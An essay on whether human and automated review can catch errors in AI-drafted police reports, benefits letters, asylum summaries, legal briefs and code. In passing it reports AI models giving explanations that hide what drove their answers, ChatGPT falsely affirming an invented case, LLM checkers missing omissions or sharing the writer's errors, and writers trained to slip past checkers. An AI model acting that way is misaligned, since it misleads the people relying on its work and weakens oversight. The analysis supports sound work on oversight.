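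But reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer than they were in Biro's experiment. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, or 22 percent, about three times a 7 percent error rate. People tend to overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated baggage X-rays missed 7 percent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. If reviewing text works similarly, the catch rate could fall as models improve.

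A fair assessment would also count the errors in replies that physicians write themselves. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes written by clinicians and found that every one differed from the recorded conversation in some important way, often by leaving out a fact. Their audit relied on language models and applied a stricter standard than most clinics would, since a good note can be brief. Still, replies that doctors write unaided can also omit facts.

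If a model makes serious errors in 7 percent of drafts, reviewers would have to catch nine in ten of them to leave only seven in 1,000 drafts. If it makes serious errors in 1 percent, reviewers who catch just a third would leave about the same number. None of the experiments on drafts and summaries found an average catch rate near 90 percent, so choosing a more accurate model may be a more realistic way for an agency to reduce errors, provided the catch rate doesn't fall too far as errors become rarer.

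An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors in a small share of the drafts they see. Airport security services do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch. The agency would have to block the planted drafts from reaching claimants. After a few months it would know roughly how many wrong deadlines its caseworkers catch, and whether they catch missing facts as often as false ones.

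## Whether thorough review cancels the benefit of automation

A caseworker would probably catch more wrong deadlines if she checked every sentence of a model's draft letter against the rules and the claimant's file. But if checking took her as long as writing the letter, the agency would have no reason to use the model. Relins and Birks think many of the tasks that organizations now give to general-purpose AI have this problem, and they call human review for those tasks "conceptually incoherent".

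### The argument against human review

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Reviewers provide real oversight only if they can find the errors in an output.
2. To find an error in a summary or an analysis, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out herself.
3. If she already knows it, she didn't need the tool. If she has to work it out, she repeats the work the tool was supposed to save.

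They conclude that an organization can't have both the full time savings and real oversight. For example, an asylum caseworker has to read the whole transcript to be sure that a summary includes every detention, and by then she hardly needs the summary.

Relins and Birks don't make the same objection to risk scores, because there the reviewer and the tool do different jobs. A probation officer who sees a high reoffending score considers whether it makes sense given information the tool didn't have, such as that the man has just moved away from the friends he used to steal with. She doesn't recalculate the score. A model that writes a summary does the job the reviewer used to do, so she has no separate contribution to make.

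They add that how well a text is written is a poor guide to whether it is correct. They cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. That study was about political persuasion, so it may not apply to a dry case summary, but it is still a mistake for a reviewer to check a summary less carefully because it reads well.

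### Checking can be easier than writing

A reviewer does not always need to know or work out the right analysis to check an output. A lawyer may need an hour to find a suitable precedent, but a colleague can confirm in a minute that the case exists. A programmer can run a unit test, a small program that checks whether code gives the expected result. If each sentence of a summary links to a page of the transcript, a caseworker can check a sentence against its page without reading the rest.

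Reviewers can catch some errors without checking the source, such as a recording. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a police report, drafted by software in Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog.

However, the quick check usually covers less than the reviewer needs to know. A real case may not support the lawyer's point, and links don't show what the text left out. People also tend to treat the quick check as thorough. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its unit tests.

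Reviewers also cannot reliably shorten the review by asking the model to explain its answer. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models gave coherent explanations that often omitted what had determined their answers.

The argument is also weaker when the reviewer already knows what the document should contain and only has to write it. A police officer who made an arrest knows what happened but still has to spend 40 minutes typing. A caseworker who has decided a claim knows her reasons before she starts the letter. A draft saves both of them typing, and they can check it against what they already know. The argument is much more convincing when the model also does the reading, as with the asylum summaries.

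Part of the problem also predates generative AI. The probation officer can't verify a reoffending score, because nobody yet knows what the man will do. She relies on testers who compared earlier scores with what later happened. Their testing applies to thousands of later scores, whereas a caseworker couldn't use a measured error rate for summaries, even if her agency had one, to find which fact is missing from the summary in front of her. This difference affects who does the checking and how often, but it doesn't make review of text incoherent.

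The remaining argument describes a trade-off between thorough review and the savings from automation. Relins and Birks say much the same when they write that these tools can deliver the promised automation "only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed". An organization may be content to keep some oversight and get only part of the savings.

### How much time is left after checking

A draft saves time if

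C + R < W

where C is the time needed to check it, R is the expected time for repairs, and W is the time needed to write the document unaided. If one draft in ten needs ten minutes of repairs, R is one minute.

Suppose a police report takes 40 minutes to write, and the officer's body camera recorded 30 minutes of the incident.

| How the officer checks the draft | Checking | Repairs | Time saved |
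| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watches the whole recording | 30 min | 1 min | 9 min |
| Watches the 10 minutes around the arrest | 10 min | 1 min | 29 min |
| Skims the draft | 5 min | 1 min | 34 min |

Even with the most thorough check, automation saves the officer nine minutes, about a quarter of what it would save if he only skimmed. An officer who watches the whole recording may also produce a better report than he would have written from memory alone.

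Whether thorough review cancels the benefit of automation depends heavily on the length of the recording. The Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, so watching the whole recording to check a draft would have taken longer than writing the report himself.

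The formula also leaves out the errors that the officer misses. Skimming saves 25 minutes more than watching the whole recording, which is worth $25 if an officer's time costs $60 an hour. If skimming lets one more serious error through in every 200 reports, such an error must cost less than $5,000 for the department to save money. A collapsed prosecution or a few weeks in jail for the wrong person could easily cost more.

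A department could therefore require reviewers to watch the full video for arrests but let them skim it for a lost bicycle. Relins and Birks object to this sorting because nobody can be sure in advance which documents will matter. A routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. This is a good reason to require another check when someone relies on a report for a new purpose, but it doesn't show that every lost-bicycle report needs a full viewing.

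### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

The leading product for drafting police reports is Draft One, from Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), software transcribes the camera's audio, and the officer can request a draft five minutes after he stops recording. He enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether he made an arrest, and can dictate or type extra details. The model then writes a draft of up to about 800 words.

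The draft can include only what somebody said aloud. The model may leave a gap marked "INSERT" where information is missing, and the officer can't submit the report until he has dealt with it. Axon also advises officers to describe what they see while they are at the scene. If nobody mentions a knife on the table, the officer has to remember to add it. This gives him a task of his own, much like the probation officer's, because he has to supply what nobody said aloud.

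Before using the full draft, officers must type their names under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and believe it is accurate. But officers who copy the text into another program can take up to half of it, in pieces of 250 characters, before signing.

Estimates of the time saved vary widely.

| Source of the estimate | Time saved |
| --- | --- |
| Axon's current marketing | Half |
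| Testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado | 82% |
| Officers using a different drafting system | 22 minutes a report, or 42% |
| Randomized trial in Manchester, New Hampshire | No meaningful saving |

Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) gives Axon's figure. The 82 percent came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, and so did the 22 minutes reported in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025). The best evidence of the four is the trial in *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), which randomized the use of AI among 85 patrol officers. It covered one department and an early version of the product, so a newer version might do better. Still, an officer who remembers the seconds it took to get a draft but forgets the minutes spent correcting it could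 sincerely overestimate the time saved.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a similar result in a small test. Three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8 percent of the content. They reported no significant time savings because they were responsible for the reports and had to check each entire draft to find the small part that needed changing.

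AI drafts could improve reports as well as save time. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing that 20 of them had started in Draft One. The officers rated those 20 no higher on overall quality and lower on accuracy. The accuracy result is fairly weak because the researchers tested five qualities. If AI made no difference to any of them and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in six. The ratings also reflect how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not how well they matched the recordings.

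### What officers change, and who can find out

Departments can choose to turn on two settings that push officers to read the draft. One inserts obvious errors that officers must remove, and the other requires them to change a minimum amount of text. An officer could satisfy both without playing the recording, by spotting the errors while reading and rewording enough sentences to meet the minimum.

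There is little public evidence about what officers change, but people in a loosely comparable position changed almost nothing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looking for faults in generative AI could have a tool draft their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 reports without any edits. One participant said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The participants had less at stake than an officer who may have to testify.

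Draft One usually leaves no record that would settle this question. A July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found that the software did not save the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon has analyzed officers' edits, however. According to an Axon document (2025), a language model summarizes the edits, a second pass removes personal details, and the company keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. Axon may therefore know more than police chiefs do about how their officers correct its drafts.

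Suppose an officer signs a police report that a model drafted from a transcript, and the report says that a driver "agreed he had been drinking". On the recording, the driver says "yeah" several times while the officer is talking, perhaps only to show that he is listening. His lawyer can play the recording and dispute the sentence, but without the model's draft she can't find out whether the officer remembers an admission or just left the model's sentence in place. If the model wrote it, the officer's signature makes a guess about a transcript look like a witness's account, and therefore like a second piece of evidence. The officer can also blame the software for a false statement of his own, and nobody can prove otherwise without the draft.

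The department is also worse off, because to prevent a repeat it needs to know whether the model often turns "yeah" into an admission, and it can learn that only by comparing many drafts with the final reports.

The original draft of a Draft One report is the only complete record of what the software contributed. An Axon director defended not saving it by comparing this to word processing, since officers have never had to save every version of a report they type. The comparison fails because the officer did not write every version of a Draft One report.

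### What California and Utah require

California and Utah regulate AI-written police reports. California's SB 524 is now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code, and Utah passed S.B. 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| | California | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | May 7, 2025 |
| Notice that AI helped write the report | Yes, naming each program | Yes |
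| What the officer must confirm | That he reviewed the report and its facts are true | That he read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| Original AI draft | Agency keeps it as long as the report | No duty to keep it |
| Record of who used the AI and which footage | Agency keeps it as long as the report | No duty to keep it |

Neither law requires the officer to watch the recording, so the five-minute skim satisfies both as long as he signs. Utah's certificate records the officer's claim that he reviewed the report. California's law lets a court test that claim, at least partly. If an unchanged draft contradicts the recording, that is strong evidence that the officer didn't check. The lack of changes alone doesn't prove carelessness, since the draft may have been right.

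When California's governor signed the law, EFF pointed out that departments would have to save the drafts themselves unless Axon changed Draft One. Axon's May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among its auditing tools, so the company appears to have changed the product.

Two gaps remain. The law requires an agency to keep "the first draft created", but an officer who dislikes that draft can add details and generate another. Read literally, the law lets the agency discard the second draft, even though it is the one he edited. Axon also doesn't store the details he dictates or types, although its log records that he provided some. If the saved draft says the driver smelled of alcohol and nobody mentions it on the recording, a lawyer can't tell whether the officer supplied that detail or the model invented it. The problem is worse when an officer uses Axon's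 option to generate a draft from his narration alone, because there may be no recording to compare it with.

The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 205* would have made safeguards more visible by requiring each agency's policy to state which safeguard settings the agency requires, which it doesn't use and which its employees can turn off. The Senate voted 28 to 0 for the bill in February 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), it came back from the House on March 6 and was filed, apparently without passing.

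The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, chose a simpler rule and refuses any police narrative written with AI assistance. The rule avoids the problem of lost drafts, and if the Manchester result holds for current versions, officers lose little time by following it.

### Lawyers who skip a one-minute check

Invented court citations are a good test of the reply that checking can be quick. A lawyer can type a case name into a legal database and see within a minute or two whether the case exists. The check requires no judgment and takes far less time than doing the research by hand. Yet invented cases reach judges often enough to suggest that quick checks alone don't make review work.

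In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first such case to become widely known, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited nonexistent decisions. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had asked ChatGPT to improve his own draft and filed the result without reading it.

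By late 2025, a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which a court had dealt with invented material, and the total is probably much higher now. Many involved people representing themselves, who may not have known where to check. Lawyers usually receive penalties ranging from a warning to a fine of several thousand dollars, though some judges have removed them from a case or referred them for discipline.

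Incentives partly explain why lawyers skip the check. Checking 20 citations at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, or $200 of work at $300 an hour. A lawyer who thought only about a $5,000 fine would save money by skipping the check whenever the chance of a fine was below 4 percent. That calculation leaves out the client, who may lose the case, and the judge and the other side, who spend hours looking for decisions that don't exist. Larger fines would help, and so would a rule that lawyers attach a copy of every decision they cite, because they couldn't download a made-up one.

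Academic reviewers also miss invented sources, even though they have no clients to lose. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Conference reviewers mostly judge a paper's ideas and may assume somebody else has checked the bibliography.

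So Relins and Birks are wrong that checking must take as long as the original work, but an organization can't assume that people will check just because it is quick. The simplest solution for citations is to have software look up every case before the court accepts the filing. A person would still have to read the decisions to see whether they support the argument.

### When there is more to review than reviewers can read

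Reviewers can also skip checks because they have too many to do. Software companies have the best records of this because their systems log who wrote each change, who approved it and whether the reviewer commented.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analyzed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer doubled. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

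| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers had a roughly fixed amount of attention and gave little of it to the extra approvals. It is unlikely that so many silent approvals followed a careful reading, though some may have.

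This is what Relins and Birks would predict, since the company got its full productivity gain only by relaxing human review. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a slow decline.

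The pressure on reviewers extends beyond one company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 surveyed developers reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when weighted by contributor, so a few active contributors may account for most of it.

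In Naito's general model, reviewers can keep up only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time they have. If that workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and Naito applies it to places where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as courts and patent offices. The effects of running short of review time are better documented. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

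A benefits agency is in an easier position because the number of letters depends on the number of claims, not on how fast a model can write, so it can work out in advance how many staff it needs for thorough checking. If it sends 1,000 letters a week and each takes 20 minutes to write, it needs about eight full-time caseworkers. If thoroughly checking and correcting a model's draft takes ten minutes, it needs about four. The agency would save half the staff time, but if it budgeted for saving nearly all of it, it would have too few caseworkers to check the drafts properly.

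## Checks that do not rely on a person reading every output

If an agency can't afford to have caseworkers check every draft thoroughly, software can do some of the checking, auditors can read a sample, or managers can rule out language models for certain tasks. The law can also make the agency pay when a letter does harm. Whether any of these can replace a caseworker's review depends on what the review was for.

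The human fallback principle aims to reduce errors overall and to give each person harmed by an error a remedy. A caseworker who corrects a deadline before the letter goes out serves both aims, by removing the error and the need for a remedy. The alternatives often serve only one. For example, a better model might cut the number of wrong deadlines from 50 to 5 in every 1,000 letters, but the five claimants who still get a wrong date need someone who can reopen their appeals.

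### Can a second model find what the first left out?

A second language model can read each draft alongside its source and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on medical notes, which AI systems now often draft from recordings of consultations. For each consultation, they listed the facts in the transcript and corrected a reference note until it matched the list. They then made copies of the notes with one error each, removing a fact in 298 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

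Removing a fact was difficult because 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the rejected attempts, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers tested eight versions of an ordinary checker and compared the scores each gave to the flawed and correct copies. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers rated the flawed copy lower 79 to 94 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. The checker used by the researchers' own company scored 52 percent on omissions.

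The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, and none worked. They told the checker to look for missing information, changed how it answered, asked it eight times, reworded its instructions, and had optimization software rewrite them. Some of these changes made the checker flag more notes with omissions, but it usually flagged more notes without omissions too. One rewritten prompt seemed to help on 20 consultations, but the gain disappeared on 47 new ones.

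Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to examine. They got better results when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note.

| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | What the reviewer receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary checker that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
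| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation from the transcript |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The separate check cost about 45 cents a note and the single prompt about 5 cents. The way the software combined the separate answers also affected how many omissions it caught. In a smaller test, a rule based on the average caught only 7.6 percent of omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. A rule that flagged a note whenever any critical fact was missing caught 20.6 percent, with the same rate of false alarms.

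Suppose the benefits agency uses the single prompt on 1,000 case summaries, 100 of which leave out an important fact. At these rates it would flag about 37 of the 100, along with 56 complete summaries. A caseworker would read 93 summaries instead of 1,000 and could correct up to 37. If she read all 1,000 and caught a third of the omissions, as physicians did in one experiment, she would correct 33. The checker would therefore greatly reduce her reading without catching fewer omissions, but it would miss 63 faulty summaries.

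But the agency couldn't count on these rates. When the researchers ran the single prompt on 261 notes from commercial products, it flagged 85 percent of those with a known omission, but also 44 percent of those in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error. With a stricter threshold, the figures fell to 32 and 5 percent. An agency would have to set the threshold using its own documents, which would require people to read some of them carefully.

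Checkers can also miss false statements that are on the page. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had two models review them. A typical error was a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models caught 12.1 percent of the errors, and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the paper. With the ordinary instructions, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

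Both models are well behind today's best, so newer ones would probably catch more. But their scores show why an agency shouldn't treat a checker's approval as evidence of quality. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to the papers the conference clearly rejected and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted, while the models gave every group at least 7.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

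A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the draft. If both have learned another program's sixty-day deadline, the checker will approve a letter that gives the wrong deadline.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

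Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10 percent of false statements and the second accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and both models accept 5 in every 1,000 false statements. If the first model accepts every false statement that the second accepts, both accept 50 in every 1,000.

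The researchers tested 15 models, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. By one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, switching to a checker from a different family would reduce shared errors from about 29 to 22 per 1,000, while halving the error rate of a same-family checker would reduce them to about 19. An agency should therefore care more about a checker's accuracy than about who made it. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models also have more strongly correlated errors, which would reduce the gain from a more accurate checker.

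Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed statements. They warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another wrote.

Adding more automated checkers helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

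Panels of checkers can be worth paying for. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 checkers that together carried only about 2.6 votes' worth of information but still beat every individual checker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent. The gain may have come from the second model's ability rather than its independence, because the combination did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model. Song also had to discard some of his data because he couldn't confirm its source.

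Using a checker's approvals to train the writer can make shared errors worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains that every false statement the checker approves teaches the writer to produce errors the checker can't catch.

The agency can avoid the problem for some facts by checking them with ordinary software instead of a language model. The software can compare the deadline in a letter with the one in the agency's rules, and it won't repeat the model's error about sixty days. The agency could go further and have the software, rather than the model, insert the deadline. This works only for details such as names, amounts and dates.

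### What 300 clean letters prove

Experienced staff can also audit a random sample of letters. Suppose they read 300 and find no errors. If 1 percent of the agency's letters contained an error, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. The agency can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is under 1 percent.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If p is the error rate and n the number of letters, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

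p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety researchers use the rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If 60 of the 300 letters were translations, the audit supports only "under 5 percent" for claimants who need one.

The rule assumes that the auditors see every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for serious side effects when they read that a drug had none. If the agency's auditors catch only a third of errors, 300 letters with no detected errors support an error rate under 3 percent, and they would need 900 to support a rate under 1 percent. If they never notice a particular kind of error, such as a missing exemption, reading more letters won't tell them how common it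 is.

An audit result also depends on what the auditors count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models audit 565 notes from three commercial medical scribes and found at least one confirmed failure in 31 percent. Two of the products had written physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. When the researchers rechecked a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with a confirmed failure ranged from 28 to 97 percent. An agency that publishes an error rate should therefore also publish its auditors' instructions.

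Even a well-run audit mostly helps reduce errors. If the agency sends 50,000 letters a year, an error rate just under 1 percent still means nearly 500 faulty letters, and a sample with no errors doesn't identify any of the people who received them. Naito adds that where errors do severe harm, what matters is their number, which can rise while the rate falls. An agency that halves its error rate but triples the number of letters it sends harms 50 percent more people.

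An audit that finds an error can help individuals. If an auditor finds the sixty-day deadline in one letter, the agency can search all its letters for the same phrase and write to everyone who received it. Omissions are harder to trace because there is no phrase to search for.

### Using narrower tools, or none

Relins and Birks would restrict the use of general-purpose models instead of relying on better checks. They recommend a narrow, purpose-built tool wherever one can do the job and the organization has the data and expertise to build it. An organization that chooses a general-purpose model should record why nothing narrower would work. They would also count any product built on such a model as general-purpose, even if its interface offers only one function.

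For the benefits agency, the narrow tool might be a form letter with blanks for the name, amount and deadline. It would be less readable than a generated letter, but staff could test it thoroughly once, and a claimant who got a wrong date could point to a particular field. The recommendation's weakness is that narrow tools often don't exist. Relins and Birks concede that in many cases agencies will lack the training data or the money, or the task will be too new. Some tasks, such as summarizing a 50-page asylum interview, can't be done with a form letter.

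One proposal for policing is to pause the operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods for testing these models on particular police tasks, and enough results to describe how the models behave. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could suspend a tool or require new tests when its supplier changed the model. The pause is meant to come before police forces adopt these systems, because a force that has already paid for one and trained its staff to depend on it will find it hard to stop using it.

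The best argument against a pause is that it would delay valuable benefits. A UK government review estimated that fully digitizing public services, partly through AI, would save more than £45 billion a year. That figure covers far more than policing or generative AI, but Relins and Birks themselves accept that the potential benefits are real, including saving officers' time and detecting serious risks to children or vulnerable adults in records that nobody has time to read. A pause would harm any child whose danger a model would have detected, although nobody may ever find out.

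Police forces may lose little by waiting to use AI for reports, since the one randomized trial of drafting software found no meaningful time saving. They could lose much more by waiting to use it for searching old case files, which they often can't do at all without software. A single pause for every use of general-purpose AI is therefore too broad.

Relins and Birks argue that each deployment has to produce its own evidence under working conditions, so the pause could also delay the evidence needed to end it. Forces could avoid this delay by having a model draft reports that nobody would use while officers wrote their own as usual. Researchers would then compare both with the recordings. This would measure the model's errors without exposing suspects to them, but it wouldn't show how carefully officers would check the model's drafts.

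### Source links and layered checks

Designers can also make errors easier to find. Linking each sentence of a draft to its source helps a caseworker check those sentences but doesn't reveal omissions. For omissions, designers could adapt the idea behind the fact-by-fact checker and have software list the facts in an asylum transcript, linking each one to the sentence in the summary that mentions it. If the summary left out a second detention, the caseworker would see that fact on screen with no sentence linked to it. A model would produce the list and could leave something out, so the Home Office should also send the claimant a copy.

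*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) combines several kinds of check. Its example is software that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. Automated tests measure each text's readability and compare its content with the prescription data. If the dose doesn't match, a safety warning is missing or the text is too hard to read, the software holds the instructions until a person reviews them. Supervisors watch overall figures, such as how often reviewers overrule the software, and adjust the thresholds. A log connects each decision to the requirement behind it.

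This would use reviewers' time better than asking them to skim everything. But nobody reviews a text that passes the automated tests, so an error the tests can't detect reaches the patient. Jerry and colleagues have built the system but have not yet tested it with users, so it is unclear how often that would happen. The log would help a patient who discovered an error, because it would show which tests her instructions had passed and whether anyone had read them.

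### Making the agency answer for its letters

A law could also let the agency choose how to check outputs and hold it responsible for the result, as the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said. An agency that has to compensate claimants must count their losses when it decides how much to spend on preventing errors.

The organization should be responsible, not the employee who approved the draft. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. A caseworker who has to approve 200 drafts in a day would be in that position.

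The main objection to compensation is that it comes late, and only to people who discover the error, can show that it caused their loss and think a claim is worth the trouble. The agency might also try to avoid liability by warning in every letter that the contents could be wrong. Similar warnings on ChatGPT helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim.

For some errors, a legislature could avoid most of these problems by requiring the agency to honor what it wrote. If the letter gives the claimant sixty days, she gets sixty days, regardless of the usual rule or any small print. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and she might never learn there had been a mistake. This requirement wouldn't help an asylum claimant whose summary left out a detention, because the Home Office didn't promise her anything in it.

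| Proposal | Fewer errors overall | Remedy for the person harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI checker | Yes, except for errors it shares with the writer | No, if it misses her error |
| Sampling audit | Yes, if the agency acts on the results | Only if auditors find her error or the same one elsewhere |
| Narrow tool | Yes, where one exists | Partly, since the error is easier to identify |
| Pause | Prevents AI errors, but also delays the benefits | No |
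| Source links | Yes, for false statements; omissions need links in both directions | Yes, if she receives the linked draft |
| Layered checks | Probably, but untested | Partly, through the log |
| Liability | Indirectly, through cost | Yes, if she finds out and claims |
| Honoring the letter | Indirectly, through cost | Yes, for promises made to her |

An agency could serve both aims by running its checkers on letters it has already sent. Whenever it got a better checker, it could recheck the past year's letters, have a caseworker confirm the flagged errors, and reopen the cases those errors had affected. Checking 50,000 letters with the single prompt, at about 5 cents each, would cost roughly $2,500, not counting the caseworker's time. The agency could then tell the claimant who appealed on day forty-five that its letter had been wrong and that it would consider her appeal after all.
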